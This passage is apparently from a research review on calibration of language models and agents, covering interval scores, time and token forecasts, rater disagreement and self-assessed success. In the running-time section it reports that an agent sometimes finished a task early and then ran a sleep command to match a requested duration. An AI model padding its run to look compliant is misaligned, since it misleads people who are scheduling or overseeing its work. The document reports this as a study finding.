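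Testing claim by claim normally requires a second language model to split the text and check each piece, which adds errors. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided the need for a second model by using tasks that have one long correct output, such as multiplying matrices or translating DNA sequences. They could then mark every element and line as right or wrong in the outputs of more than 50 models.

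Confidence often failed to distinguish correct individual elements from incorrect ones, even where it still did so for whole lines. Models that reasoned first were more accurate, but their confidence was less reliable at ranking correct elements above incorrect ones. Once an answer contained mistakes, later elements were more likely to be wrong.

Amit and colleagues distinguish two ways of calculating AUROC for long answers: pooling the claims from all answers, or comparing claims only within each answer. Suppose a model writes an easy answer with 9 right claims and 1 wrong one, all at 95% confidence, and a hard answer with 1 right claim and 9 wrong ones, all at 40%. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most of the right claims are in the easy answer. Within each answer the AUROC is 0.5, because every claim has the same confidence. A reader could use these confidence figures to decide which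 answer to distrust, but not to find the one false claim in the good answer.

### Work without an answer key

All these tests use questions that someone has already settled, and most have short answers. Much of the work people give to automated systems has no settled answer when the system responds. Nobody knows exactly how long a building project will take until it ends, and two competent examiners can disagree about an essay without either being wrong. To measure calibration in such cases, an evaluator must first define the outcome, for instance as the average mark of three examiners. The system's confidence is then judged by its agreement with those examiners, so the system will look well calibrated if it shares their biases.

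Good calibration on trivia is also weak evidence of good calibration on other tasks. Moon's converted probabilities lost their advantage when moved from one set of short factual questions to another, and those sets differ far less than trivia differs from marking essays or estimating costs. Some of the methods can still be run without an answer key. For example, one can ask a model to grade the same essay ten times and measure the spread of the marks. But without known outcomes, nobody can tell how much spread is too much or whether all ten marks are too generous.

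## Estimates of quantities, time and effort

A confidence level attached to a single-number estimate is hard to interpret. An estimate of 20 hours will rarely be exactly right, so "80% sure of 20 hours" is meaningless unless someone defines how close counts as right. A range avoids this problem. If a system reports "14 to 26 hours, 90% sure", users can check whether the actual time fell within the range once the job is finished. Over many jobs, about 90% of such ranges should contain the true value.

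### Scoring a range

Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Coverage alone is easy to game. A system could make its 90% ranges extremely wide nine times out of ten and extremely narrow the tenth time, and their coverage would be perfect. Width alone is also a poor measure, because a single number has the least width possible even when it is wrong.

In 1972, the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score that adds the width of a range to a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is proportional to the distance by which the range missed, and for a 90% range it is 20 times that distance. Lower scores are better. Suppose a job takes 7 days. A range of 2 to 4 days has a width of 2 and misses by 3, so it scores 2 + 20 × 3, or 62. A range of 1 to 8 days includes the true value, so it scores 7, its width. If the job had taken 3 days, the narrower range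 would have had the better score, 2 compared with 7.

The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of misses that the range allows, or 20 for a 90% range, 40 for a 95% range and 200 for a 99% range. With this multiplier, honest ranges get the best expected score. Raising the upper end of a 90% range by one day adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but subtracts 20 if the true value lies beyond the new end. The change therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of exceeding the new end is more than 1 in 20. The best upper end is the value that the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being exceeded. The same argument puts 5% below the lower end, which leaves 90% in between.

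The Winkler score is in the units of the answer, so one question about a national budget can outweigh a thousand questions about people's ages. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) solves this by applying the score to logarithms, so that ratios count instead of differences. An estimate that is half the true value then gets the same penalty whether the job takes a day or a year. On this version, the range of 1 to 8 days scores 2.1 and the range of 2 to 4 days scores 11.9.

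### How often stated ranges hold the truth

In three recent tests, language models gave ranges at a stated confidence level, and researchers counted how many contained the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built FermiEval from the rough-estimation questions of a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The researchers had calculated these from raw data so that the models couldn't just recall a published figure. QuantSightBench has 1,000 questions about quantities later reported in the news, and the models tested on it could search an archive of earlier articles.

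| Test | Confidence the ranges claimed | Ranges that held the true value |
|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and setting |
| QuantSightBench | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |

The ranges were too narrow in every test. Comparing the rows doesn't show which kind of question is hardest, because the tests also differed in the models they used and the help those models received. FermiEval mainly used small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini. All three tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These models may give better ranges, since newer models in QuantSightBench generally did better than older ones from the same company.

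In FermiEval, the requested confidence level hardly affected how often ranges contained the true value. GPT-4o mini's ranges did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it used only part of its distribution of plausible answers, so its ranges omit the extremes whatever level the user requests. This hypothesis fits the flat results, but they did not observe the effect directly. Larger models respond somewhat better. In QuantSightBench, the ranges widened as the requested confidence rose from 80% to 95%, though they still contained the true value too rarely.

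The missing uncertainty may be present in the model's output probabilities. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to each power of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the same three levels. Kumaran's multiple-choice experiments also suggested this for models that answer without extended reasoning. At the 90% level, however, the wider ranges worsened the Winkler score from 28 to 33, because the extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed.

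In QuantSightBench, all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so a reader can take an unusually wide range as a warning. But the ranges widened far too little for very large quantities. Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time for answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time for answers above 100,000.

Even wide ranges can miss the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict algorithms' performance. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, yet the median model's ranges contained the true value 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges chosen at random. These models would have needed better estimates as well as more caution.

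More reasoning does not reliably improve the coverage of a model's ranges. Hobor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made the ranges wider overall without significantly improving coverage. Coverage depended more on the choice of model, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In QuantSightBench, more effort raised the coverage of Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

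### Widening ranges with past errors

Conformal prediction, which sets the width of new ranges from errors on past cases, corrected most of the shortfall in coverage in both tests of the method. Epstein and colleagues measured how far each past answer fell outside the model's range, then moved both ends of every new range outwards by the same distance. Coverage came close to the requested level for all the models. At the 99% level, the average Winkler score fell from 293 to 119.

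A score of 119 is still very high on a scale where one unit is a power of ten. Either the repaired ranges must be extremely wide or the few remaining misses must be extremely large, and either way a user would learn little from the ranges.

Hobor and colleagues widened each range in proportion to its original width, so estimates the model was less sure of still got wider ranges. Suppose a model estimates 30%, with a range of 25% to 35%, which is 10 points wide. If past errors require a margin of three times that width, the new range is 30% plus or minus 30 points, or 0% to 60%. After this correction, coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and subject.

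Higher confidence levels require more past data. A 95% range needs at least 19 comparable past cases, because with fewer, even a margin as wide as the largest past error cannot guarantee 95% coverage. A 99% range needs at least 99 cases and a 99.8% range needs 499, so FermiEval's 500 training questions were barely enough for the strictest level it tested.

Hobor and colleagues had 100 questions on each subject and, for each model and effort level, used 30% of the answers to calculate the correction. With 30 answers, the margin for a 95% range is the largest of the 30 past errors, measured relative to the stated width, so one extreme error can widen every later range. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 past answers as too small, but even 18 are too few to guarantee 95% coverage.

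Neither correction removes a bias in the estimates. On the American health survey, the median of the models' estimates was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Widening such ranges equally in both directions wastes half the extra width on even less plausible values. Someone who has past cases should first check whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low and, if so, shift them.

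### An agent's own running time

An agent's estimate of its own running time should be among the easiest to check, because the actual time is known as soon as the task ends. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from science questions to reimplementing software. Each agent then did the same tasks in separate sessions with no time limit.

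| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Typical miss when asked to work for a set time | 1.77 times | 1.18 times | 2.86 times |

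The typical miss counts a 30-minute forecast for a 10-minute task the same as a 10-minute forecast for a 30-minute task, since both are off by a factor of 3. In the average ratio, those two errors cancel. Comparing the two rows shows how much past records could help correct the forecasts. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, and dividing them all by 3 would remove that bias. Astra's average ratio was only 1.4, so most of its error is scatter that no constant factor can correct. A range could express that scatter, but the prompt asked only for a single number, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents knew how unsure they should be.

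Forecasts can also be about right on average but of little use for telling a short task from a long one. In a preliminary study on software reimplementation, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict roughly an hour and a half whatever the task. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked good, but they were like those of the system in the first section that always reports 70%. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its forecasts were four times too long. In the main experiment, by contrast, forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times.

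Astra followed requested durations much more closely than it forecast its own running time. When told to work for a set time, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. An agent can do this by checking a clock, without knowing how long the task needs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that could be judged from their logs, it appeared to finish early and then run an explicit sleep command. For scheduling agents, a record of past task times is therefore more useful than how closely they keep to a requested duration.

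Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, ran a smaller test with 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.11 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.60 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models tended to forecast too low, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the actual times. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

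Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was quicker, GPT-5 chose correctly twice. Garikaparthi picked these pairs to mislead anyone who judges by difficulty, so the result shows that GPT-5 relies on apparent difficulty, but it doesn't measure how often doing so gives the wrong answer on ordinary tasks.

These errors probably arise because a model's training text describes how long work takes people, while its own speed depends on hardware, server load and tools that it cannot observe. The models do allow for being faster than people, but often not by enough. In another preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

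### Forecasts of token use

Companies usually charge for agents by the token, a chunk of text that the model reads or writes, so users also want to know how many tokens a task will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents inspect software repairs and predict their token use before starting. Unlike the estimates discussed above, all the models' predictions were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

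Much of the difficulty in predicting an agent's token use comes from rereading. At each step the agent sends the model everything that has happened so far, and the user pays for all of it again. If the first request has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more, the model reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 210,000 over 20, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the cost of reading. Bai and colleagues found that agents' predictions were more accurate for the number of tokens they would write than for the number they would read.

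Some of the variation also cannot be forecast. When a model attempted the same task four times, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases it was thirty times the lowest. A calibrated range must cover this spread between runs even if the forecaster understands the task perfectly. Experts' difficulty ratings help only a little. Of the repairs that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average for repairs they expected to take over an hour.

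In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a range at every step of a task instead of a single number at the start. On successful software repairs, the ranges for the remaining tokens contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the estimates were too low more often than too high. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most repairs but didn't give the best ranges, so a model that is better at a task won't necessarily be better at estimating it.

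A separate predictor trained on past runs gives better ranges than the agents' own. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) recorded 11,712 runs on 240 tasks and used them to train a statistical model to predict token use. Its 90% ranges at the start of a task contained the true total 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' ranges. The model's ranges fell short of 90% even though Ouyang and colleagues had already widened them using separate tasks. Its single-number forecasts at the start of a task were hardly any better than the agents'. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, the average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecast.

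### How people estimate work

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. In the best-known study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. About 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

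Professionals estimating software projects also give ranges that are too narrow. Magne Jørgensen summarised the evidence in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014). When developers are 90% confident, or almost certain, that a range includes the actual effort, it does so only 60% to 70% of the time. For most models in QuantSightBench, the ranges included the correct answer 60% to 70% of the time or slightly more often, though on entirely different questions.

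Like the models in FermiEval, people give ranges of about the same width over a wide span of requested confidence levels, as Teigen and Jørgensen found in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005). When asked afterwards how likely their "90%" ranges were to be right, people often said 50% or less. This suggests that a simple way to improve estimates is to fix the range first and ask for the probability. People answer "How likely is this job to take more than twice the estimate?" more realistically than "Give a range that you are 90% sure of."

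People can misjudge a tool's effect even after using it. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with the tools.

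METR's later data suggest a speed-up of uncertain size. An update in February 2026 estimated that developers who had returned from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with a range that also included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers didn't submit tasks that they no longer wanted to do without AI. The developers' mistaken beliefs in the first trial are still good evidence that impressions of time saved can't replace records of time spent.

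People and agents therefore need different corrections. A manager who increases every estimate by half would improve the students' forecasts but make Sol's worse. Each correction has to be based on a record of that estimator's own estimates and their outcomes.

### Models that estimate human effort

Language models also estimate work that people will do. Many software teams rate each planned feature in story points, a relative measure of effort with no fixed number of hours. In "planning poker", team members choose a value independently, discuss any large differences and choose again until they agree. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes a system in which language models take part in these rounds. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on past features and their story points, and report that the system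 was more accurate than earlier deep-learning methods in most comparisons.

In these comparisons, accuracy means agreement with the number of points a team had assigned, which is itself a human estimate. A model could match these estimates perfectly and still repeat the team's habitual underestimates. Teams also differ in what they mean by a point, so Bui and colleagues adapt the model to each project.

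Their system gives a single value and no range. The discussion format also discards a possible sign of uncertainty. If four estimators independently choose 3, 3, 5 and 13 points, someone may see a difficulty the others have missed, or the description may be unclear. After discussion the team records only one number, so the estimate looks as certain as one for a feature that everyone rated 5 from the start. Keeping the first-round values would take no extra work, and comparing their spread with the hours each feature took would show whether the spread predicts overruns.

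### Choosing which number to quote

Someone who has a range often still has to give one number for a quotation, a deadline or a budget. The best number depends on how much harm an error does in each direction. Suppose each hour of underestimation does three times as much harm as an hour of overestimation. Raising a quotation by an hour then prevents 3 units of harm if the job turns out to be longer and adds 1 unit if it turns out to be shorter. The increase is worthwhile as long as the chance of a longer job is above 1 in 4, so the best quotation is the 75th percentile, the value that 75% of such jobs do not exceed. In general, if each hour of underestimation does u units of harm and each hour of overestimation does o units, the best percentile is 100u/(u + o).

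Suppose ten similar jobs took 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 26 and 40 hours. The table gives the average penalty for several estimates, each quoted for all ten jobs.

| Quotation | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| 11 hours (the median) | 18.0 |
| 15 hours (the mean) | 15.6 |
| 18 hours (the 75th percentile) | 15.0 |
| 26 hours | 16.6 |

The median has the highest expected loss of the four, although it is the natural answer to "How long will it probably take?" If overestimating were worse than underestimating by the same ratio, the best estimate to quote would be the 25th percentile, 8 hours.

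A system that gives only point estimates can still supply a percentile if someone has kept its past results. Dividing each past job's actual time by its estimate and sorting the ratios gives the multiplier for any percentile. If 75% of past jobs took no more than 1.6 times their estimate, multiplying a new estimate by 1.6 gives an estimate of the 75th percentile. For an agent that overestimates as much as Sol, the multiplier could well be below 1.

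The percentile should apply to the quantity whose error matters, which may be the total for a hundred jobs rather than the time for each one. Quoting 18 hours for each job gives a total of 1,800 hours. But if the jobs are independent and vary like the ten above, the total has only about a 25% chance of exceeding 1,570 hours, because long and short jobs largely cancel out. They cancel much less if a shared cause, such as a faulty tool, delays all of them at once.

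### When a range calls for a handover

If the best decision is the same at both ends of a range, the system can decide, even if the range is wide. Suppose it estimates that a job will take 14 to 26 hours and must choose whether to accept it. If the deadline is in 40 hours, it should accept. If the deadline is in 20 hours, the job would finish on time at 14 hours but not at 26, so the system should pass the case to a person or look for more information. Even a narrow range can call for a handover if the best decision changes within it.

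The width of the range determines how cautious this rule is. A 90% range leaves 5% on each side, so the system may decide alone only if its decision has at most about a 5% chance of being wrong. With the costs in the earlier deferral example, the system should decide alone whenever its confidence is above 85%. That threshold corresponds to a 70% range, which leaves 15% on each side. With a 90% range, the system would defer to people on many cases it should decide itself.

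All this assumes the range is calibrated. If an agent's 90% range for token use lies entirely within the budget, the chance of exceeding the budget should be at most 5%. But the agents' own ranges in the TokenCast experiment missed the true total 47% of the time. If most of those misses were underestimates, as in the other token studies, the chance of exceeding the top of the range was several times higher than 5%. Ranges therefore need correcting against past results before anyone uses them to decide which cases a person sees.

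A handover also helps only if the person can estimate better, and people's 90% ranges are often too narrow. Someone who knows the client, or can ask what an unclear request means, may narrow the range considerably, but someone who sees only the same description may just add a second guess. When little is lost by stopping partway, another option is to start the work and estimate again. Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a spending limit that followed TokenCast's updated forecasts. The runs used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than under a fixed limit that let the same share finish.

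## Judgements of quality and of the system's own work

Quality often has no single correct answer, so anyone testing a system's confidence in a judgement of quality must first decide which outcome the stated probability refers to. The outcome could be that the work passes a set of tests, or that a particular expert, most of a panel or a randomly chosen rater would approve of it.

### Confidence when raters disagree

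Suppose that 60% of raters prefer summary A and 40% prefer summary B, and a system picks A with 95% confidence. Its choice matches the majority, but its confidence overstates how much the raters agree, because someone who reads "95%" will expect almost all of them to prefer A. The table shows the correct confidence in A for different definitions of the outcome.

| Outcome | Correct confidence |
|---|---|
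| One randomly chosen rater prefers A | 60% |
| Most of 3 randomly chosen raters prefer A | 65% |
| Most of 65 randomly chosen raters prefer A | 95% |
| Most of all raters prefer A | 100% |

Researchers usually take the majority's choice as the truth, which penalises a system for describing the raters accurately. If 60% of raters chose the majority answer in every case, a system that always reported 60% confidence in that answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, while one that always reported 95% would have an ECE of 0.05. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same effect in real data. Their data had 100 new votes on each of about 1,500 pairs of sentences, picked because earlier raters had disagreed about how the two sentences relate. An "oracle" that reported the actual vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, while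 an ordinary trained classifier had 0.14.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the system's probabilities with the raters' vote shares case by case, by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. If the system gives 95/5 and the raters split 60/40, the distance is 0.35. On this measure, temperature scaling hardly helped. It cut the classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer cases matched the raters almost exactly than before scaling.

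Recalibration can make calibration worse when raters disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a constructed data set in which raters split 70/30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling based on majority labels reduced the ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the raters from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label for the disputed group was always the same, so the procedure treated those cases as certain and increased the classifier's confidence.

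Their simplest remedy is to label each case with the vote of one randomly chosen rater. If raters split 60/40 in favour of answer A on each of 100 cases, the majority label is A every time, but a single random vote is A about 60 times, so the correction learns to give A a probability of 60%. In tests on four data sets, one vote per case worked as well as the full vote shares, although the raters in the two medical sets were simulated. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that, for ratings of cyberbullying severity, correcting a model's probabilities after training recovers most of the raters' distribution. Both corrections need individual votes, which a team loses if it stores only the majority's choice.

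### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Software tests check whether code works without relying on a vote. They leave out much of what people mean by quality, such as whether code is easy to maintain, but they can be used to check an agent's opinion of its own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes about four files on average. Separate sessions of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. These sessions could read the code but not run it. The session that made the estimate after the work also saw the finished patch, which contains the agent's proposed changes.

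The table gives the results before and after the work. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported overconfidence, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text gives them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
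| Predicted after looking for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Answering 50% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than any model scored in any of these conditions. The models' best score was 0.26, from Claude Opus 4.5 after it looked for bugs.

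All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before attempting the tasks than afterwards, even though the later session had more information. The intervals are too wide to confirm this for any one model, since even the most successful model solved only 35 tasks. The agreement between the three models is also weak evidence, because three results would all point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

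Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the effect, if real, occurs because a finished patch draws attention to whether the code looks reasonable and away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name that the browser's engine uses for the setting. Code can look tidy even with the wrong name in it. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing session put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

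In the bug-hunting condition, the prompt told the reviewing session to look for faults before giving an estimate. On a library catalogue task, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition that made the software fetch a missing field, and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance; the patch failed. Across all tasks, this instruction reduced overconfidence in every model, but each review cost more than twice as much.

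Lower estimates are more useful if they fall further for bad patches than for good ones. The bug-hunting instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, so the model became less confident overall but no better at finding faulty patches. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But with an AUROC of only 0.58, the recalibrated estimates are probably close to 35% for almost every task, which makes them little help in choosing patches to check. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates by 18 and 16 points on failed patches but by only 5 and 8 points on successful ones. This suggests a real gain in discrimination, though both differences could be due to chance.

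Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. It fell about as much on tasks where Claude succeeded as on those where it failed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes a similar test in which the working agent itself gave an estimate after every step. The agents worked on 499 software repairs from an easier set, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident and more overconfident as they worked. Only one of the ten models tested, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident, and only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The two studies differ in models, tasks and who makes the estimate, so the direction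 in which confidence drifts may depend on the set-up. The drift was not a reliable sign of how the task would end in either study.

### Contracts worth a dollar

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. To test how such estimates affect decisions, the researchers then offered models paid contracts for similar tasks. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1 and declining earned nothing. With these stakes, accepting pays on average whenever the chance of success is above 50%.

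Each model received nine contracts in a row and saw the results of those it had accepted. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold in estimated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The thresholds also show how a model weighs gains against losses. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only when its estimate is above 60%. At exactly 60%, accepting and declining are equally attractive to it. If gaining a dollar is worth 1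 and losing one is worth x, then 0.6 + 0.4x = 0, so x is −1.5, and the loss counts one and a half times as much as the gain. All the models were risk-averse in this way.

But the models' estimates were too high. If a model estimates an 80% chance of completing a contract when the true chance is 50%, it expects to earn 60 cents but earns nothing on average. It would accept the contract even with a cautious threshold of 60%.

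Experience helped some models, but GPT-4.1 barely changed and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Accepting fewer contracts can raise profit even when the model ranks them no better than before. For example, suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on each of ten contracts, of which it can complete seven, and 80% on each of ten others, of which it can complete three. Accepting all twenty earns nothing, but accepting only the first ten earns $4.

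The test of rationality is lenient because models stated the probability and the decision in the same short reply. The two would be consistent even if the number only reflected the model's readiness to accept work. This is a serious possibility, since in Kumaran's experiments a model's stated confidence predicted its commitment to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The practical result is hardly affected, because the model accepts work it cannot do in either case.

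A more recent test shows the same combination of inflated estimates and a useful ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) covers 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The model put its chance of solving each one at 61.7% on average, but solved only nine (10.3%). The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than answering 50% every time, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or higher, and 3 of the other 61. Its estimates would therefore be poor for predicting how many problems it will solve, but reasonable for deciding which to try first.

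### Asking about effort or ability

A model can report more about its own work than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took and the model's ability to do it. The researchers treated these ratings only as possible predictors of error and left open whether a model experiences anything like effort.

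Effort and ability usually predicted errors at least as well as confidence. On average, the best scale for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best of seven scales was picked after seeing the results, so part of its lead is luck. Effort was most informative for tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while ability and confidence more often did best on recall questions. A model can recall a false fact as easily as a true one, so low effort is weak evidence that a recalled answer is correct. On every scale, errors were harder to predict for subjective tasks than for objective ones.

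Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked models to consider these matters before answering hard questions, and allowed them to abstain. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that were correct, excluding abstentions.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| May abstain | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Consider confidence first | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
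| Consider effort first | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Consider confidence, effort and ability first | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

A higher percentage may partly mean that the model abstained more often. F1, the measure of abstention quality, doesn't rule this out. It combines the share of abstentions that avoided an error with the share of all errors avoided. On Claude's questions, effort raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.59, but abstaining from every question would have scored 0.84. The ratings taken after the answers are therefore better evidence that effort helps than the abstention results are.

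### Models that grade other work

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to decide which of two replies a person would prefer. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that these judges are overconfident too. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how far judges' confidence exceeded their agreement with people, and tried to reduce the gap by simulating several raters. For each of five annotators, they showed the judge five examples of that annotator's preferences and asked for its verdict. They then averaged the resulting probabilities, which lowers confidence when the simulated raters disagree.

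The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a set of replies to general requests.

| Judge and source of confidence | Agreement with people | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, stated figure | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, output probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simulated raters with random preferences | 72.0% | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simulated raters | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |
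| Mistral 7B, stated figure | 61.8% | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral 7B, simulated raters | 68.4% | 0.075 | 0.632 |

GPT-4 Turbo kept most of its improvement when the example preferences were random, so much of the benefit may come from averaging over varied prompts and a smaller part from imitating real differences in taste.

An imperfect judge also distorts overall scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 60% of a system's answers are good, its pass rate will be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%. Measuring the judge's two error rates on cases that people have also graded makes it possible to work backwards from 66% to 60%. The corrected figure's margin of error must account for uncertainty in those rates as well as in the pass rate.

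### Escalating uncertain comparisons

The method in *Trust or Escalate* first gives each comparison to a cheap judge model. If that judge's confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and if even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system abstains. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. With those settings, the method guarantees that for at least 90% of random draws of the calibration cases, the true agreement rate on the comparisons the system decides will be at least 90%.

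To choose a threshold for one judge, the method uses several hundred comparisons that people have already made. Like Shen's procedure from the section on deferral, it tests each threshold using the highest error rate compatible with the results. But it tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and lowering it slightly each time it passes until one fails. It then keeps the last threshold that passed.

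Shen's procedure has to divide the permitted chance of error among all the thresholds it tries. Jung and colleagues don't have to, because their method tests thresholds in a fixed order and can only end up with a bad one by accepting the first bad one it reaches, which is a single test. However, one unlucky result early on ends the search. The argument also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls.

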